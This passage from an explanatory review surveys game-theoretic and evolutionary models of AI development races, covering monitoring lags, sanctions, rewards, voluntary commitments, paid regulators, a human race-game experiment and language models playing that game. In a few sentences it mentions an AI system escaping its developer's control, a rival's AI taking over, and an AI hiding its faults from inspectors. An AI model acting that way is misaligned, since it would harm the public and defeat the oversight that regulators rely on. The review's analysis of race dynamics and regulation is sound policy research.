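Cooperation can also be unsafe. Fudenberg and Koh find that when two developers are patient enough, there is an equilibrium in which they take turns developing beyond the safety threshold, and both prefer it to pacing. Each accepts some danger during its rival's turn in return for a profitable turn of its own. People outside the two companies would also be exposed to the danger, without receiving any of the profits.

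### How late is too late

A threat to resume racing doesn't work if the rival can't see a breach of the agreement. AI companies often run their most capable models internally before releasing them, so outsiders may see only older models. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a monitoring lag, L. A model becomes visible, profitable and dangerous only when its developer deploys it, L units of time after building it.

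A developer that secretly goes at full speed gains a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival notices. The rival then races too but can't close the gap. If the effective hazard lies between the two cutoffs and the actual hazard always stays below the second cutoff, pacing holds only up to a maximum lag L*, at which cheating and pacing are worth the same.

With a constant hazard of 0.9 and the other values from the example, cheating is worth

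0.417 − 0.072 × e^(−2.4L)

With no lag this is 0.345, the value of racing together, because the rival responds at once. It reaches 0.40, the value of pacing, when L is about 0.61. By then the cheat has built up a lead of 0.30. The longest lag changes quickly with the hazard:

| Constant hazard | Longest lag at which pacing holds |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
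| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | Any |

At a hazard of 0.6, developers can pace only if they see each other's work almost immediately. At 1 or more, they can pace without any monitoring, because even a lead that nobody notices isn't worth the extra danger. Monitoring therefore matters most when the danger is moderate, or when developers think it is. In this version, racing together remains an equilibrium at every monitoring lag, so fast monitoring makes pacing possible but doesn't guarantee it.

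A developer can benefit from showing its unreleased models to its rival, who then has less reason to fear a hidden lead. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator working inside the company could report on these models. For OpenBrain and DeepCent, the lag would include the time an evaluator takes to notice a secret training run, report it and convince the other government.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) considers a similar problem, in which two governments choose at a single review date whether to pause or secretly advance. Without monitoring, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. The version the paper solves leaves out discounting and the chance of a catastrophe before the cheating is discovered. Either would make late discovery a weaker penalty for the cheating government, so the governments would need more monitoring. How much they are willing to pay for it depends on how much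 better off they would be if both paused.

### A rival's strength and a rival's conduct

These results seem to conflict with the precipice model, in which knowing everyone's capability often makes a race more dangerous. The results differ partly because developers in Fudenberg and Koh's models learn whether a rival is holding back, rather than how strong it is, and can change what they do in response.

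The launch of Sputnik in October 1957 shows how news of a rival's strength can speed up a race. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe how the United States had underestimated Soviet progress, and President Eisenhower had given little priority to speed in the American satellite programme. After the launch, he pushed the delayed Vanguard project forward, and the first American satellite followed four months later. The United States had learned that the Soviet Union was ahead, but had not learned of any Soviet restraint that it could have matched.

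Neither group of models refutes the other, because each omits the reason information matters in the other. Developers in the precipice model can't reward restraint, while those in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* can't cut corners on safety at a given speed, so learning that a rival is close doesn't tempt them to do so. Stafford and colleagues come closest to combining the two, since developers in their model can see each other's progress and choose how much risk to take. They expect openness to reduce the danger between bitter rivals if it brings them level, but to increase it if it makes a developer that was hopelessly behind able to compete.

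An agreement between OpenBrain and DeepCent might therefore work best if inspectors confirmed that both had stopped training without revealing how good their systems were. This is hard in practice, because inspectors who measure computing power to check for a secret training run also learn something about the developer's capability, which *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models as the sum of past speeds. An inspector who told each side only whether the other had kept to the agreement would reveal less than an exchange of test results.

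Even information about conduct can do harm at first, as detection gets faster. *Racing to Ruin* shows this in its example with a hazard of 1, when a developer thinks its rival has about an 8 per cent chance of being rational. If the average delay in detecting a stop is longer than about 2.3 units of time, rational developers can stop together. If it is between about 2.3 and 0.56 units, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. Below 0.56 units, rational developers can stop together again.

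Slow news helps here because a developer loses more by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped. A developer that is supposed to stop at the start could keep racing until it has that proof. If the rival is rational, waiting lowers the developer's payoff by 5.9 when the average delay is 4, but by only 4.5 when it is 2. If the rival never stops, waiting avoids the 0.44 loss from stopping alone. Weighted by odds of 0.09 to 1 that the rival is rational, the loss from waiting is 0.53 at a delay of 4 and 0.41 at a delay of 2. Because 0.41 is less than 0.44, each developer prefers to wait at the shorter delay, so neither stops and the proof never comes. Stopping first and letting the news persuade the rival is better only when detection is faster still.

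In this example, the reversal occurs only when trust is between about 7 and 12 per cent. With a hazard of 0.55, the range is about 53 to 57 per cent. In either case, developers with more trust than this can still stop together when detection is faster, and those with less couldn't have done so anyway. Because the range is narrow, the reversal is a weak argument against monitoring in general. It matters more for a scenario in which OpenBrain and DeepCent are about to stop on trust alone and someone proposes modestly better surveillance, because each might then decide to wait and see what the other does.

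## Evolutionary models of safe and unsafe developers

In evolutionary models, each developer follows a set strategy, such as always skipping safety precautions, until it switches to another, mainly by copying a developer that earns more. It doesn't work out its best choice from what it expects its rivals to do. Researchers use these models to study which strategies spread and whether developers end up better or worse off, and to compare sanctions, rewards, voluntary agreements and ways of paying regulators.

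### Copying whoever earns more

In *To regulate or not*, Han and colleagues study a population of 100 developers. The method works like this:

1. Every developer has a strategy, which it follows in every race.
2. Developers race in pairs, and each one's payoff is its average over races against the others.
3. One developer compares its payoff with that of another, chosen at random, and may copy the other's strategy.
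4. Very rarely, a developer switches to a random strategy instead.
5. After many repetitions, the result is the share of time that the population has spent on each strategy.

If developer A earns f₁ and developer B earns f₂, A copies B with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β(f₂ − f₁)))

β measures how strongly developers respond to differences in payoff. If β is 0.1, a developer that earns 50 copies one that earns 60 with a probability of 73 per cent. The richer developer would copy the poorer one with a probability of 27 per cent, so a worse strategy can still spread by luck.

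Because random switches are so rare, the whole population nearly always uses the same strategy. Occasionally one developer tries a different strategy, which either dies out or takes over. Han and colleagues calculate the chance of each possible takeover and derive the long-run shares from those chances.

When a game has two Nash equilibria, as the stag hunt does, imitation usually selects one of them. In a large population, strategy A is more likely to displace B than the reverse if

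(A against A) + (A against B) > (B against A) + (B against B)

where each term is the payoff to the strategy named first. This is the same test for risk dominance as in the stag hunt.

Developers that imitate can't hold back in the hope that others will follow. In *Both eyes open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) concede that large AI companies may look further ahead and imitate less. They defend the imitation model as a first approximation, since companies face uncertainty about many different applications of AI. The model probably suits companies that release a stream of products better than it suits OpenBrain and DeepCent, which race only once and have no earlier winners to copy.

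### A race to a nearby prize

In Han and colleagues' model, developers race to complete W steps. A safe developer completes one step per round and pays a cost c for its precautions. An unsafe developer pays nothing and completes s steps per round, where s is greater than 1. The first to finish gets the prize, B, and developers that tie share it. Each round, developers also divide an income b from ordinary AI products in proportion to their speed.

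An unsafe developer has a probability p of a setback that wipes out everything it has earned, including the prize. In each round, customers may also discover its unsafe conduct, in which case it loses that round's income. In the main version, both risks fall only on the unsafe developer.

Developers have three strategies: always safe, always unsafe, and conditionally safe, which means starting out safe and then copying the rival's previous move.

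In a short race, the prize per round, B/W, is so much larger than ordinary income that the income hardly matters. Suppose s is 1.5, B/W is 100 and p is 0.6. Two safe developers share the prize, so each earns 50 per round. Two unsafe developers finish in two-thirds of the time, which raises the average to 75 each, but they have only a 40 per cent chance of keeping it, so the expected payoff is 30 each. An unsafe developer that races a safe one wins the whole prize, worth 150 per round, so with the same 40 per cent chance its expected payoff is 60, while the safe one gets nothing.

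| | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe developer earns** | 50 | 0 |
| **Unsafe developer earns** | 60 | 30 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, and unsafe conduct spreads easily. When β is 0.1, a single unsafe newcomer takes over a population of 100 safe developers about 65 per cent of the time.

The same steps give the limits for any speed. In units of B/W, two safe developers earn 1/2 each and two unsafe ones earn (1 − p)s/2. Developers are therefore better off if all are safe when

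p > 1 − 1/s

An unsafe developer earns (1 − p)s against a safe one, which gets nothing. By the test for risk dominance, safe conduct spreads when 1/2 is greater than (1 − p)s + (1 − p)s/2, or

p > 1 − 1/(3s)

The dilemma zone lies between these limits. All developers there would do better if all were safe, yet unsafe conduct spreads. When s is 1.5, the zone covers setback probabilities from 33 to 78 per cent. Han and colleagues call the range below it the innovation zone, because developers there earn more by taking risks, and the range above it the compliance zone, because safe conduct spreads there without help.

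Part of the dilemma zone is a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma. When the setback probability is above 1 − 1/(2s), or 67 per cent in the example, a developer facing a safe rival earns less by being unsafe than by being safe, so two developers that trusted each other could both stay safe. At 70 per cent, for instance, an unsafe developer earns 45 against a safe rival and 22.5 against an unsafe one.

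Unsafe conduct still wins in the long run, because safe developers do better than unsafe ones only when they make up more than about 82 per cent of the population. Chance need only turn about 18 developers unsafe to tip a safe population. With β at 0.1, a lone unsafe newcomer tips it about once in 700 attempts. A lone safe newcomer practically never converts an unsafe population, because chance would first have to turn about 82 developers safe. However, if newcomers are rare, a safe population could last a very long time before one of them tips it. The long-run share of each strategy may therefore be a poor guide to a race that lasts only a few years.

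A conditionally safe developer does no better in a short race than one that is always safe. By the time it sees its rival's first unsafe move, the rival is half a step ahead. Both then go at the same speed, so the rival stays ahead and takes the whole prize. Responding to a rival works better in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* because profits there depend on the size of the lead, and a developer that responds quickly keeps its rival's lead small.

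With more than two developers in each race, the dilemma zone grows. Its upper limit becomes

1 − 1/(N × H × s)

where N is the number of developers in the race and H is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on up to 1/N. Five developers raise the limit from 78 to 94 per cent. A safe developer gets a share of the prize only if every rival is safe too, and that becomes less likely as the group grows. The lower limit stays at 33 per cent, since a larger group divides the prize into smaller shares whether its members are safe or not.

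These formulas predict sharp changes in behaviour. In a related race game, *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) calculates that the share of unsafe play should be 99.2 per cent at low private risk, 98.0 per cent at medium risk and 1.9 per cent at high risk. The paper notes that such figures describe strategies in a population after long selection. They do not measure single decisions, such as those people make in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*.

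### When the prize is far away

If the race is long enough, income from each round matters more than the prize at the end. Han and colleagues study this case with a million steps, a prize of 10,000, an income of 4 per round and a safety cost of 1. Two safe developers then earn about 1 each per round. Two unsafe developers, if undetected, each earn 2 multiplied by the chance of avoiding a setback. Developers therefore earn more when all are unsafe than when all are safe, as long as the probability of a setback is below 50 per cent.

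Conditional safety now works, because one bad round in a million barely reduces a developer's total payoff. In Han and colleagues' formulas, it replaces unsafe conduct when the probability of a setback is above 25 per cent. Between 25 and 50 per cent, the population becomes safe even though developers would earn more if they all took risks.

Detection strengthens the effect. If customers detect unsafe conduct half the time, an always safe developer wins so many customers from an unsafe rival that safety spreads even with no risk of a setback. When that risk is below 33 per cent, however, developers would earn more if all were unsafe. Han and colleagues conclude that long races may call for encouraging risk-taking, including by monitoring less.

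This result comes partly from how the model treats conditionally safe developers. Against an unsafe rival, they are unsafe from the second round on, but the formula for their payoff doesn't deduct anything for setbacks. If they faced the same risk of a setback as their rival, they would displace it only when that risk was above 50 per cent, the same threshold above which safety becomes better for all developers. There would then be no reason to encourage risk unless developers were monitored, in which case the reason would remain because developers that are always safe would still spread.

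### How a sanction becomes over-regulation

An obvious remedy for a race in the dilemma zone is to penalise unsafe conduct. In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) let developers penalise each other. A punisher always acts safely, but it responds to a rival's unsafe move by slowing the rival down, which also reduces its own speed. In practice, it might report misconduct to the authorities or the media, or refuse to work with the rival.

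If punishment lowers both developers' speeds by 1, then in the example with a speed of 1.5, the punisher stops and the unsafe developer slows to 0.5. At a setback probability of 60 per cent, the unsafe developer's expected payoff against a punisher falls from 60 to about 20. Punishers can displace unsafe developers when the setback probability is above about 60 per cent, whereas safe developers that don't punish can do so only above 78 per cent.

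Punishment works even though it slows the punisher as much as the rival. A safe developer would probably have lost to an unsafe one anyway, so it gives up little by stopping. The improvement may not last. When all developers are safe, there is nobody to punish, so developers that are safe but don't punish can gradually replace those that do, and unsafe developers can then return.

Over-regulation, in which punishment suppresses risks that developers are better off taking, occurs when punishment slows the punisher only a little and the rival a lot. Suppose it cuts the punisher's speed by 0.3, to 0.7, and the unsafe rival's by 1, to 0.5, so that the punisher wins the race. If the setback probability is only 10 per cent, two unsafe developers earn 67.5 each and two safe ones earn 50 each. A punisher earns about 70 against an unsafe rival, more than unsafe developers earn against each other,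 so punishment spreads. As it does, the average payoff falls from 67.5 to about 50.

To avoid this, a regulator would have to apply the sanction only in the dilemma zone. That requires knowing both the setback probability and how much speed developers gain by being careless. Han (2023) acknowledges in *Evolutionary game theory* that the data for this are usually missing when a technology is new.

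Rewards avoid this problem in the model. A rewarder speeds up a safe rival by one amount, g, and loses another amount, k, from its own speed. Rewarders can displace unsafe developers when

p > 1 − (1 + g − k)/(3s)

If g is 3 and k is 1.5, the limit falls from 78 to 44 per cent. Rewarders never become common, because other safe developers take the reward without giving any, but they help safe developers displace unsafe ones. When the setback probability is low, the population moves from rewarding to being safe without rewarding, and then back to being unsafe, so rewards don't suppress profitable risks.

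Han and colleagues recommend rewards when the level of risk is unclear, and sanctions when it is known to be high, as with new aircraft designs or medical products. In most of the dilemma zone, sanctions reduce unsafe conduct at least as much as rewards do. Rewards do better only when they are expensive and very effective.

### Committing before the race starts

A regulator that doesn't know the risk could instead let developers choose whether to expose themselves to sanctions. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021), two rivals can promise to act safely before they race. The commitment takes effect only if both agree. Only a developer that breaks it faces a sanction, so one that openly refuses to commit can act unsafely without penalty.

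Some developers keep their commitment and punish a partner that breaks it. They act safely with a committed partner but unsafely with a rival that refuses to commit. With the payoffs from the earlier example and a setback probability of 60 per cent, a developer that refuses to commit earns 30 whoever it meets, because its rivals also act unsafely. A committed punisher also earns 30 against such a developer but earns 50 against another committed punisher, so commitment spreads.

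If the setback probability p is 10 per cent, a developer that refuses earns 67.5 in every race, while two committed developers earn 50 each. Refusal therefore spreads instead of commitment, and nobody punishes it. Ignoring the small cost of arranging the agreement, commitment beats refusal when p is above 1 − 1/s, the same threshold above which developers are better off if all are safe. Developers can find this threshold without a regulator, though the comparison assumes that imitation has revealed the payoffs of each choice.

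Commitment succeeds where conditional safety fails in a short race because developers learn a rival's intentions before the race starts. Commitments must still be enforced against cheats, which commit and then go at full speed. A cheat earns 60 from a partner that keeps its promise and never punishes. In the simulations, cheats survive in some cases where punishment hurts the punisher as much as the cheat. An outside institution can impose the sanction instead, and Han and colleagues find similar results whether it lowers a cheat's speed by 1 or by 0.5.

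Han's (2022) overview of this research, *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory*, compares the alternatives across the whole range of speeds and setback probabilities. Unconditional sanctions reduce unsafe conduct in both the dilemma zone and the innovation zone. Sanctions tied to a voluntary commitment reduce it substantially in the dilemma zone without affecting it in the innovation zone.

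Imposing the sanction would be the hard part of an agreement between OpenBrain and DeepCent. In the model, a developer discovers a broken promise after one round and can then slow down the developer that broke it. Two governments may discover a violation much later and may have no reliable way to slow each other's research.

### Paying the regulators

Sanctions also depend on someone making the effort to detect unsafe conduct. In 2019, Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed regulatory markets, in which governments set safety targets and AI companies must hire licensed private regulators to show that they meet those targets. Bova and colleagues examine whether such regulators would do their job. They model a population of 50 regulators and another of 50 developers, in which members copy the more successful members of their own population.

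A regulator can be high quality, which costs it 1 and gives it a 60 per cent chance of detecting unsafe conduct, or low quality, which costs nothing but gives it no chance of detection. A regulator that catches an unsafe developer slows that developer to half the speed of a safe one. Developers observe a regulator's quality before choosing how to behave, so one strategy open to them is to be safe only if the regulator is high quality.

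In the worked case, s is 1.5, B/W is 100 and the setback probability is 60 per cent, as in the earlier example. Under a high-quality regulator, a safe developer with an unsafe rival expects a payoff of 40 instead of 0, because the regulator may catch the rival and slow it down. This makes safe conduct worthwhile. Under a low-quality regulator, the payoffs do not change and unsafe conduct spreads.

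The government can pay a bounty of 1.2 for each unsafe developer a regulator catches. Alternatively, it can pay every regulator 1.2 and take the money back from those that let an unsafe developer through, which Bova and colleagues call a vigilant incentive. The regulators' payoffs are:

| What developers do | Bounty, high quality | Bounty, low quality | Vigilant, high quality | Vigilant, low quality |
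|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a high-quality regulator | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

Under the bounty, a regulator earns more from low quality in every row. A larger bounty would reward good regulators only while developers kept getting caught. Once developers learned to behave safely under a good regulator, the regulator would have nobody to catch and would lose its investment. It would then stop investing, and developers would go back to unsafe conduct.

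The vigilant incentive rewards regulators for deterring unsafe conduct. When developers are safe only under a high-quality regulator, a high-quality regulator earns 0.2 and a low-quality one earns nothing. For high-quality regulators to earn more, the payment has to be larger than the extra cost of quality divided by 1 − d², where d is a low-quality regulator's chance of detecting unsafe conduct. If d is zero, any payment above 1 is enough. If low-quality regulators caught half of unsafe developers, they would keep their payment more often, so the payment would have to be above 1.33.

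Regulators can still become complacent. If developers are safe out of habit, a low-quality regulator earns 1.2 and a high-quality one only 0.2, so quality declines until some developers take advantage by being unsafe. A higher payment would help, but above about 2.8, high quality would be more profitable even when every developer was unsafe. Regulators would then invest in detection where the risks were low, which brings back over-regulation. The strength of detection involves a similar trade-off, and Bova and colleagues find that a detection rate of around 60 per cent best matches developers' conduct to their collective interest.

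They also find that vigilant incentives balance these aims better than direct government regulation when the risk is uncertain. But the government can justify taking the money back only if it discovers the unsafe conduct that private regulators missed. If an AI system hides its faults, that may be as hard as the original inspection.

### When some developers have more rivals

In the models so far, every developer races every other. In reality, one company may compete in many markets and another in only a few. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, put developers on a network, where they race and copy only their neighbours.

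The shape of the network affects how often developers act unsafely. The results hardly change on a grid where every developer has four or eight neighbours. In scale-free networks, most developers have few connections and a few hubs have very many. Unsafe conduct becomes much less common there in short races, and the dilemma zone shrinks but does not disappear.

The payoffs from the earlier example show how this can happen. A developer's success is its total payoff from all its races, so a safe hub with 20 safe neighbours earns 1,000. An unsafe neighbour with four safe rivals earns only 240, so it is likely to copy the hub. An unsafe hub would start with 1,200, but its income would fall to 600 as its neighbours copied it. Being imitated therefore reduces an unsafe hub's success but not a safe hub's. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divide each developer's payoff by its number of neighbours, the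 hubs' advantage disappears and the results resemble those on a grid.

In another version of the model, some developers are made permanently safe whatever they earn, starting with the best connected, the hubs. In a short race with a setback probability of 50 per cent, converting the hubs sharply reduces unsafe conduct, and converting less connected developers adds less. When the setback probability is 10 per cent, most other developers keep taking risks because they are profitable. In a long race, one permanently safe developer in the largest hub, 0.1 per cent of the population, is usually enough to make everyone safe. This happens even when developers would earn more by taking risks, so the intervention can itself cause over-regulation.

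Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest that regulators could concentrate on a few influential companies. That seems reasonable for companies that sell many products in separate markets, where a large company's practices may become the standard. There is less reason to expect DeepCent to copy a cautious OpenBrain, because they are competing for a single prize and OpenBrain would not have income from 20 other races to make its caution look successful.

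### Whose welfare counts

The advice to encourage risk when a setback is unlikely depends on the definition of welfare, which Han and colleagues take to be the developers' average payoff. The innovation zone extends to a setback probability of 33 per cent if careless developers are 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, and to 67 per cent if they are three times as fast. A company might accept those odds if it stood to lose only a new product of its own, but the public would have good reason to object if a setback meant a dangerous system escaping its developer's control.

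Counting outsiders can make a large difference. Suppose the speed is again 1.5 and one race in ten ends in a disaster that costs both developers everything and also harms other people. Over the race, two unsafe developers together gain more than two safe ones, by about 23 per cent of the prize. That gain disappears if the harm to others is more than about 2.3 times the prize. The average payoff of developers also leaves out any benefit to outsiders from getting useful products sooner, which would count in favour of speed.

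Later work has begun to include people other than developers. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025) adds a population of users, who can learn about unsafe products from the media and refuse to adopt them. In this model, media coverage can lead developers to make safer products, but not if the coverage is unreliable, or if consulting it or making products safe costs too much. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) still lists the effects of users' trust and of public scandals as open questions, and notes that existing models concentrate on winner-takes-all races.

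The case for taking risks also depends on measuring payoffs per round. Two unsafe developers share the same prize as two safe ones but get it sooner, so their average per round is higher. Using this average makes sense if they can start another race immediately, but the total may matter more if the race happens only once. With a 10 per cent chance of a setback, an unsafe developer facing another unsafe one expects 45 per cent of the prize, compared with 50 per cent if both are safe. If payoffs are measured as totals, the innovation zone disappears and the dilemma zone covers setback risks from zero to 67 per cent, however fast unsafe developers are. Getting the prize sooner would still have some value, but much less than if developers could keep winning new prizes at the same rate.

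Han and colleagues checked whether their results change when a setback also harms the other developer. In this version, a safe developer with an unsafe rival loses a share of its payoff, anywhere from none to all, when the rival has a setback. For short races, neither limit of the dilemma zone moves, because the safe developer would have lost the prize anyway and has almost no payoff to lose.

In long races, shared setbacks make unsafe conduct more common, because being careful no longer protects a developer's income. Han and colleagues count this as a welfare improvement, since the added risk-taking raises developers' average payoff. That conclusion would be hard to defend if the setback also harmed the public.

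Their check leaves the payoffs of two unsafe developers unchanged, although each could now ruin the other. Suppose either can cause a disaster that wipes out both their payoffs, and their risks are independent. If each has a 60 per cent chance of a setback, the chance that both avoid a disaster is 16 per cent, so each earns 12 instead of 30. At a speed of 1.5, the dilemma zone would then run from about 18 to 71 per cent instead of 33 to 78. Developers would have a collective reason to be safe at a much lower level of risk, even ignoring harm to anyone else.

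The check also limits each disaster to the developers in one race. The worst payoff is zero, and developers compare expected payoffs that already include the chance of a setback. This is plausible for product failures that happen often enough for others to notice. But nobody can watch who has succeeded so far and learn the odds of a catastrophe that would end every race. Until such a catastrophe happens, an unsafe developer that beats a safe one appears to earn 150, not 60, so others have even more reason to copy it.

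## What people and language models do in the race game

Evolutionary models of the race game can predict that players switch almost completely from unsafe to safe play as private risk rises from medium to high. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han paid people to play such a game and found about the same share of unsafe moves at both risk levels.

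### A race for two pounds

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website where people take part in paid studies, and 340 finished. Of the rest, 87 ran out of time and 27 failed a comprehension test five times. Participants received £2 for about 20 minutes, plus a bonus of up to £5 that depended on how they played.

Participants played in pairs, each as a company racing for "technological supremacy". The instructions didn't mention AI. In every round, both players chose a safe or an unsafe move at the same time and then saw each other's choice. A safe move took a player forward 1 step and an unsafe move 1.5 steps. Each round also paid each player 1 unit if both chose safe moves and 2 units if both chose unsafe ones. If their choices differed, the unsafe player got 2.4 units and the safe player 0.6. A hundred units were worth £2.

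The player who had gone further by the end won 100 units, and tied players split them. A race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth on had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The expected length was therefore nine rounds, though the instructions mistakenly gave it as ten.

Only winners and tied players risked a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in the race. Its probability was the player's share of unsafe moves multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. With a maximum of 60 per cent, a winner who had made three unsafe moves in nine rounds had a 20 per cent chance of losing everything. Players who finished behind kept their round payments, however many unsafe moves they had made.

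### What the level of risk changed

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two hypotheses in May 2024, before collecting data, and the data supported neither. They had expected people to play safe more often with a cap of 90 per cent than with one of 60 per cent. They had also expected a person's taste for risk to predict unsafe play, especially at the higher cap.

From the second round on, participants chose the unsafe move 55.8 per cent of the time at a cap of 60 per cent and 56.4 per cent at a cap of 90 per cent, a difference of 0.03 standard deviations. With a sample of this size, the true difference could be as large as about six percentage points in either direction, but even that would be small compared with the change in incentives. Raising the cap from 60 to 90 per cent cuts the expected payoff for two players who always choose the unsafe move from 27 units each to 7, while two who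 always choose the safe move still expect 59 each.

Before the race, each participant chose one of six coin-flip gambles, ranging from a certain 28 units to an even chance of 2 or 70, so that the experimenters could measure their appetite for risk. People who chose the riskier gambles were no more likely to play unsafe.

Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10 per cent cap after seeing that people weren't behaving as their model had predicted. At this cap, participants played unsafe 64.0 per cent of the time, about a third of a standard deviation more than in either of the other groups. The difference is barely significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.049). One caption in the paper gives the opposite direction, but the paper's averages contradict it.

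This comparison is also weak because the three groups played at different times and differed in their make-up. South Africans were 69 per cent of the group with the 10 per cent cap, 23 per cent of the group with the 60 per cent cap and 43 per cent of the group with the 90 per cent cap. The caps make no significant difference in regressions that account for nationality, age, sex, taste for risk and the influence that paired players have on each other.

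### Answering the opponent

After finding support for neither hypothesis, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the 2,888 decisions that participants made after the first round. They chose these analyses after seeing the data, so the results can guide another experiment but don't test a prediction.

The clearest pattern is that people were more likely to play unsafe after their opponent had just done so, which multiplied the odds by about 2.4. Someone who would otherwise have played unsafe half the time would do so 70 per cent of the time after an unsafe move by the opponent. In the most detailed regression, that figure is 65 per cent if the player's own last move was safe and 73 per cent if it was unsafe.

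The size of this effect is uncertain. In the preregistered type of regression, which gives each pair its own baseline, the figure rises only from 50 to 57 per cent when the player's own last move was safe, and the result just misses significance (p = 0.057). This estimate may be too low, since a pair's baseline partly reflects how the two players have already influenced each other. The larger estimate may be too high, because a player who is inclined to be unsafe provokes unsafe moves from the opponent and then plays unsafe again, perhaps without reacting to the opponent at all. Fernández Domingos and Han caution against reading these associations as causal.

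Participants who opened with an unsafe move had 34 per cent higher odds of playing unsafe later, but the estimate shrinks and is no longer statistically significant when the regression includes recent moves and positions.

The evidence is weaker for the effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title. This effect is clearest after a round in which both players chose safe. A player who was then one step further behind had about 34 per cent higher odds of choosing unsafe, enough to raise a probability of 50 per cent to 57. The result is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant if the regression leaves out the first move (p = 0.11). After a player's own unsafe move, the coefficients imply the opposite pattern, with players who were further ahead more likely to choose unsafe again. In a simpler regression that assumes position has the same effect throughout, being ahead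 goes with slightly more unsafe play.

Even a solid effect wouldn't necessarily show fear of falling behind, because the rules reward the same behaviour. An unsafe move earns 1.4 units more than a safe one whatever the opponent does, and a player who finishes behind never faces a setback. A player who can't catch up should therefore always play unsafe. A player who is certain to win a nine-round race at the 90 per cent cap should play safe, because each unsafe move adds 10 percentage points to the chance of losing everything, which lowers the expected payoff by about 11 units.

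### What the four-strategy model adds

Fernández Domingos and Han then built an evolutionary model to explain what they had seen. They kept the three strategies from Han and colleagues' model (always safe, always unsafe, and a copier that starts safe) and added a copier that starts unsafe.

The model helps to explain why unconditional safety is hard to sustain. Against a player who is always safe, a player who starts unsafe and then copies its opponent makes one unsafe move, plays safe for the rest of the race and wins by half a step. Over nine rounds at the 90 per cent cap, its chance of a setback is 10 per cent, so it gets about 99 units on average, compared with 59 if it plays safe throughout. Always playing safe is therefore not a Nash equilibrium at any of the three caps. At the 90 per cent cap, the only equilibrium strategy is to start safe and then copy.

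That result depends partly on losers being immune to setbacks. Against an opponent who is always unsafe, a copier that starts safe stays half a step behind and never risks a setback. It collects 16.6 units over nine rounds, while two players who are always unsafe expect 6.8 each at the 90 per cent cap. A player in this game can therefore do better by losing to a reckless rival than by matching it. But if OpenBrain lost the race to a reckless DeepCent, a takeover by DeepCent's AI would ruin OpenBrain too.

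The model's fit to the data is less informative. When players strongly imitate success, the model produces a near-total swing from unsafe to safe play, which people didn't show. To come close to the experimental figures, Fernández Domingos and Han had to make imitation very weak and random changes of strategy common. With those settings, a player who earns 50 units more than another has a 62 per cent chance of being the one copied, compared with 50 per cent by pure chance. If all four strategies were equally common, half of all moves would be unsafe, so this much randomness alone brings the model close to the observed 56 to 64 per cent. The fit shows that simple copying rules are compatible with the data, but many other rules would be too.

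### Language models in the same game

For *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), a team that included both researchers behind the human experiment had seven language models play the game against copies of themselves. The models were GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano from OpenAI; Gemini 3 Flash, 3.1 Flash-Lite and 3.5 Flash-Lite from Google; and Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 from Anthropic. The five from OpenAI and Google are small, cheaper versions, although the paper calls all seven frontier models.

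Over the first five rounds, people played unsafe 56 per cent of the time. The models ranged from 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Sonnet 5 at 22, Opus 5 at 33 and GPT-5.4-nano at 54. They also reacted to risk in different ways. The table gives the percentage of unsafe moves at each cap for people and for the five smaller models, each of which played ten races per cap (the human figures leave out the first round):

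| Player | Cap of 10% | Cap of 60% | Cap of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100 | 80 | 70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 72 | 54 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84 | 71 | 63 |
| People | 64 | 56 | 56 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58 | 50 | 57 |
| GPT-5-nano | 12 | 15 | 15 |

The Gemini models made fewer unsafe moves as the risk rose, which is what the experimenters had expected people to do. Opus 5 changed the most, from almost all unsafe moves at the lowest cap to almost none at the highest.

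The researchers also used an algorithm with no predefined strategies to group the players' first five rounds by similarity. It found eleven common patterns, all of which occurred among the people. Every Opus 5 race fell into two of them, as did 93 per cent of Sonnet 5's, while 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's fell into three. Part of this contrast is unsurprising, because the human sample contains 340 different people, while each model's sample consists of 60 plays by one system. One person who played 60 times might be fairly predictable too. But a simulation that uses copies of one model for every developer would have the same lack of variety.

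GPT-5.4-nano shows why a matching average isn't enough. Its overall rate of unsafe play is within two points of the human one. To find out what drove the choices, the researchers trained a separate statistical model on each group's decisions and measured how much it relied on each piece of information. The opponent's last move carried 48 per cent of the weight for people and 7 per cent for GPT-5.4-nano. Someone who used this model to study whether one developer's restraint spreads to another would have the right amount of unsafe play and almost none of the reaction to rivals. Sonnet 5 comes close to people on that measure, at 51 per cent, but it played unsafe less than half as often. (Opus 5's 43 per cent is misleading. Both copies switched between safe and unsafe play according to the cap, so each copy's last move mostly revealed what the cap was.)

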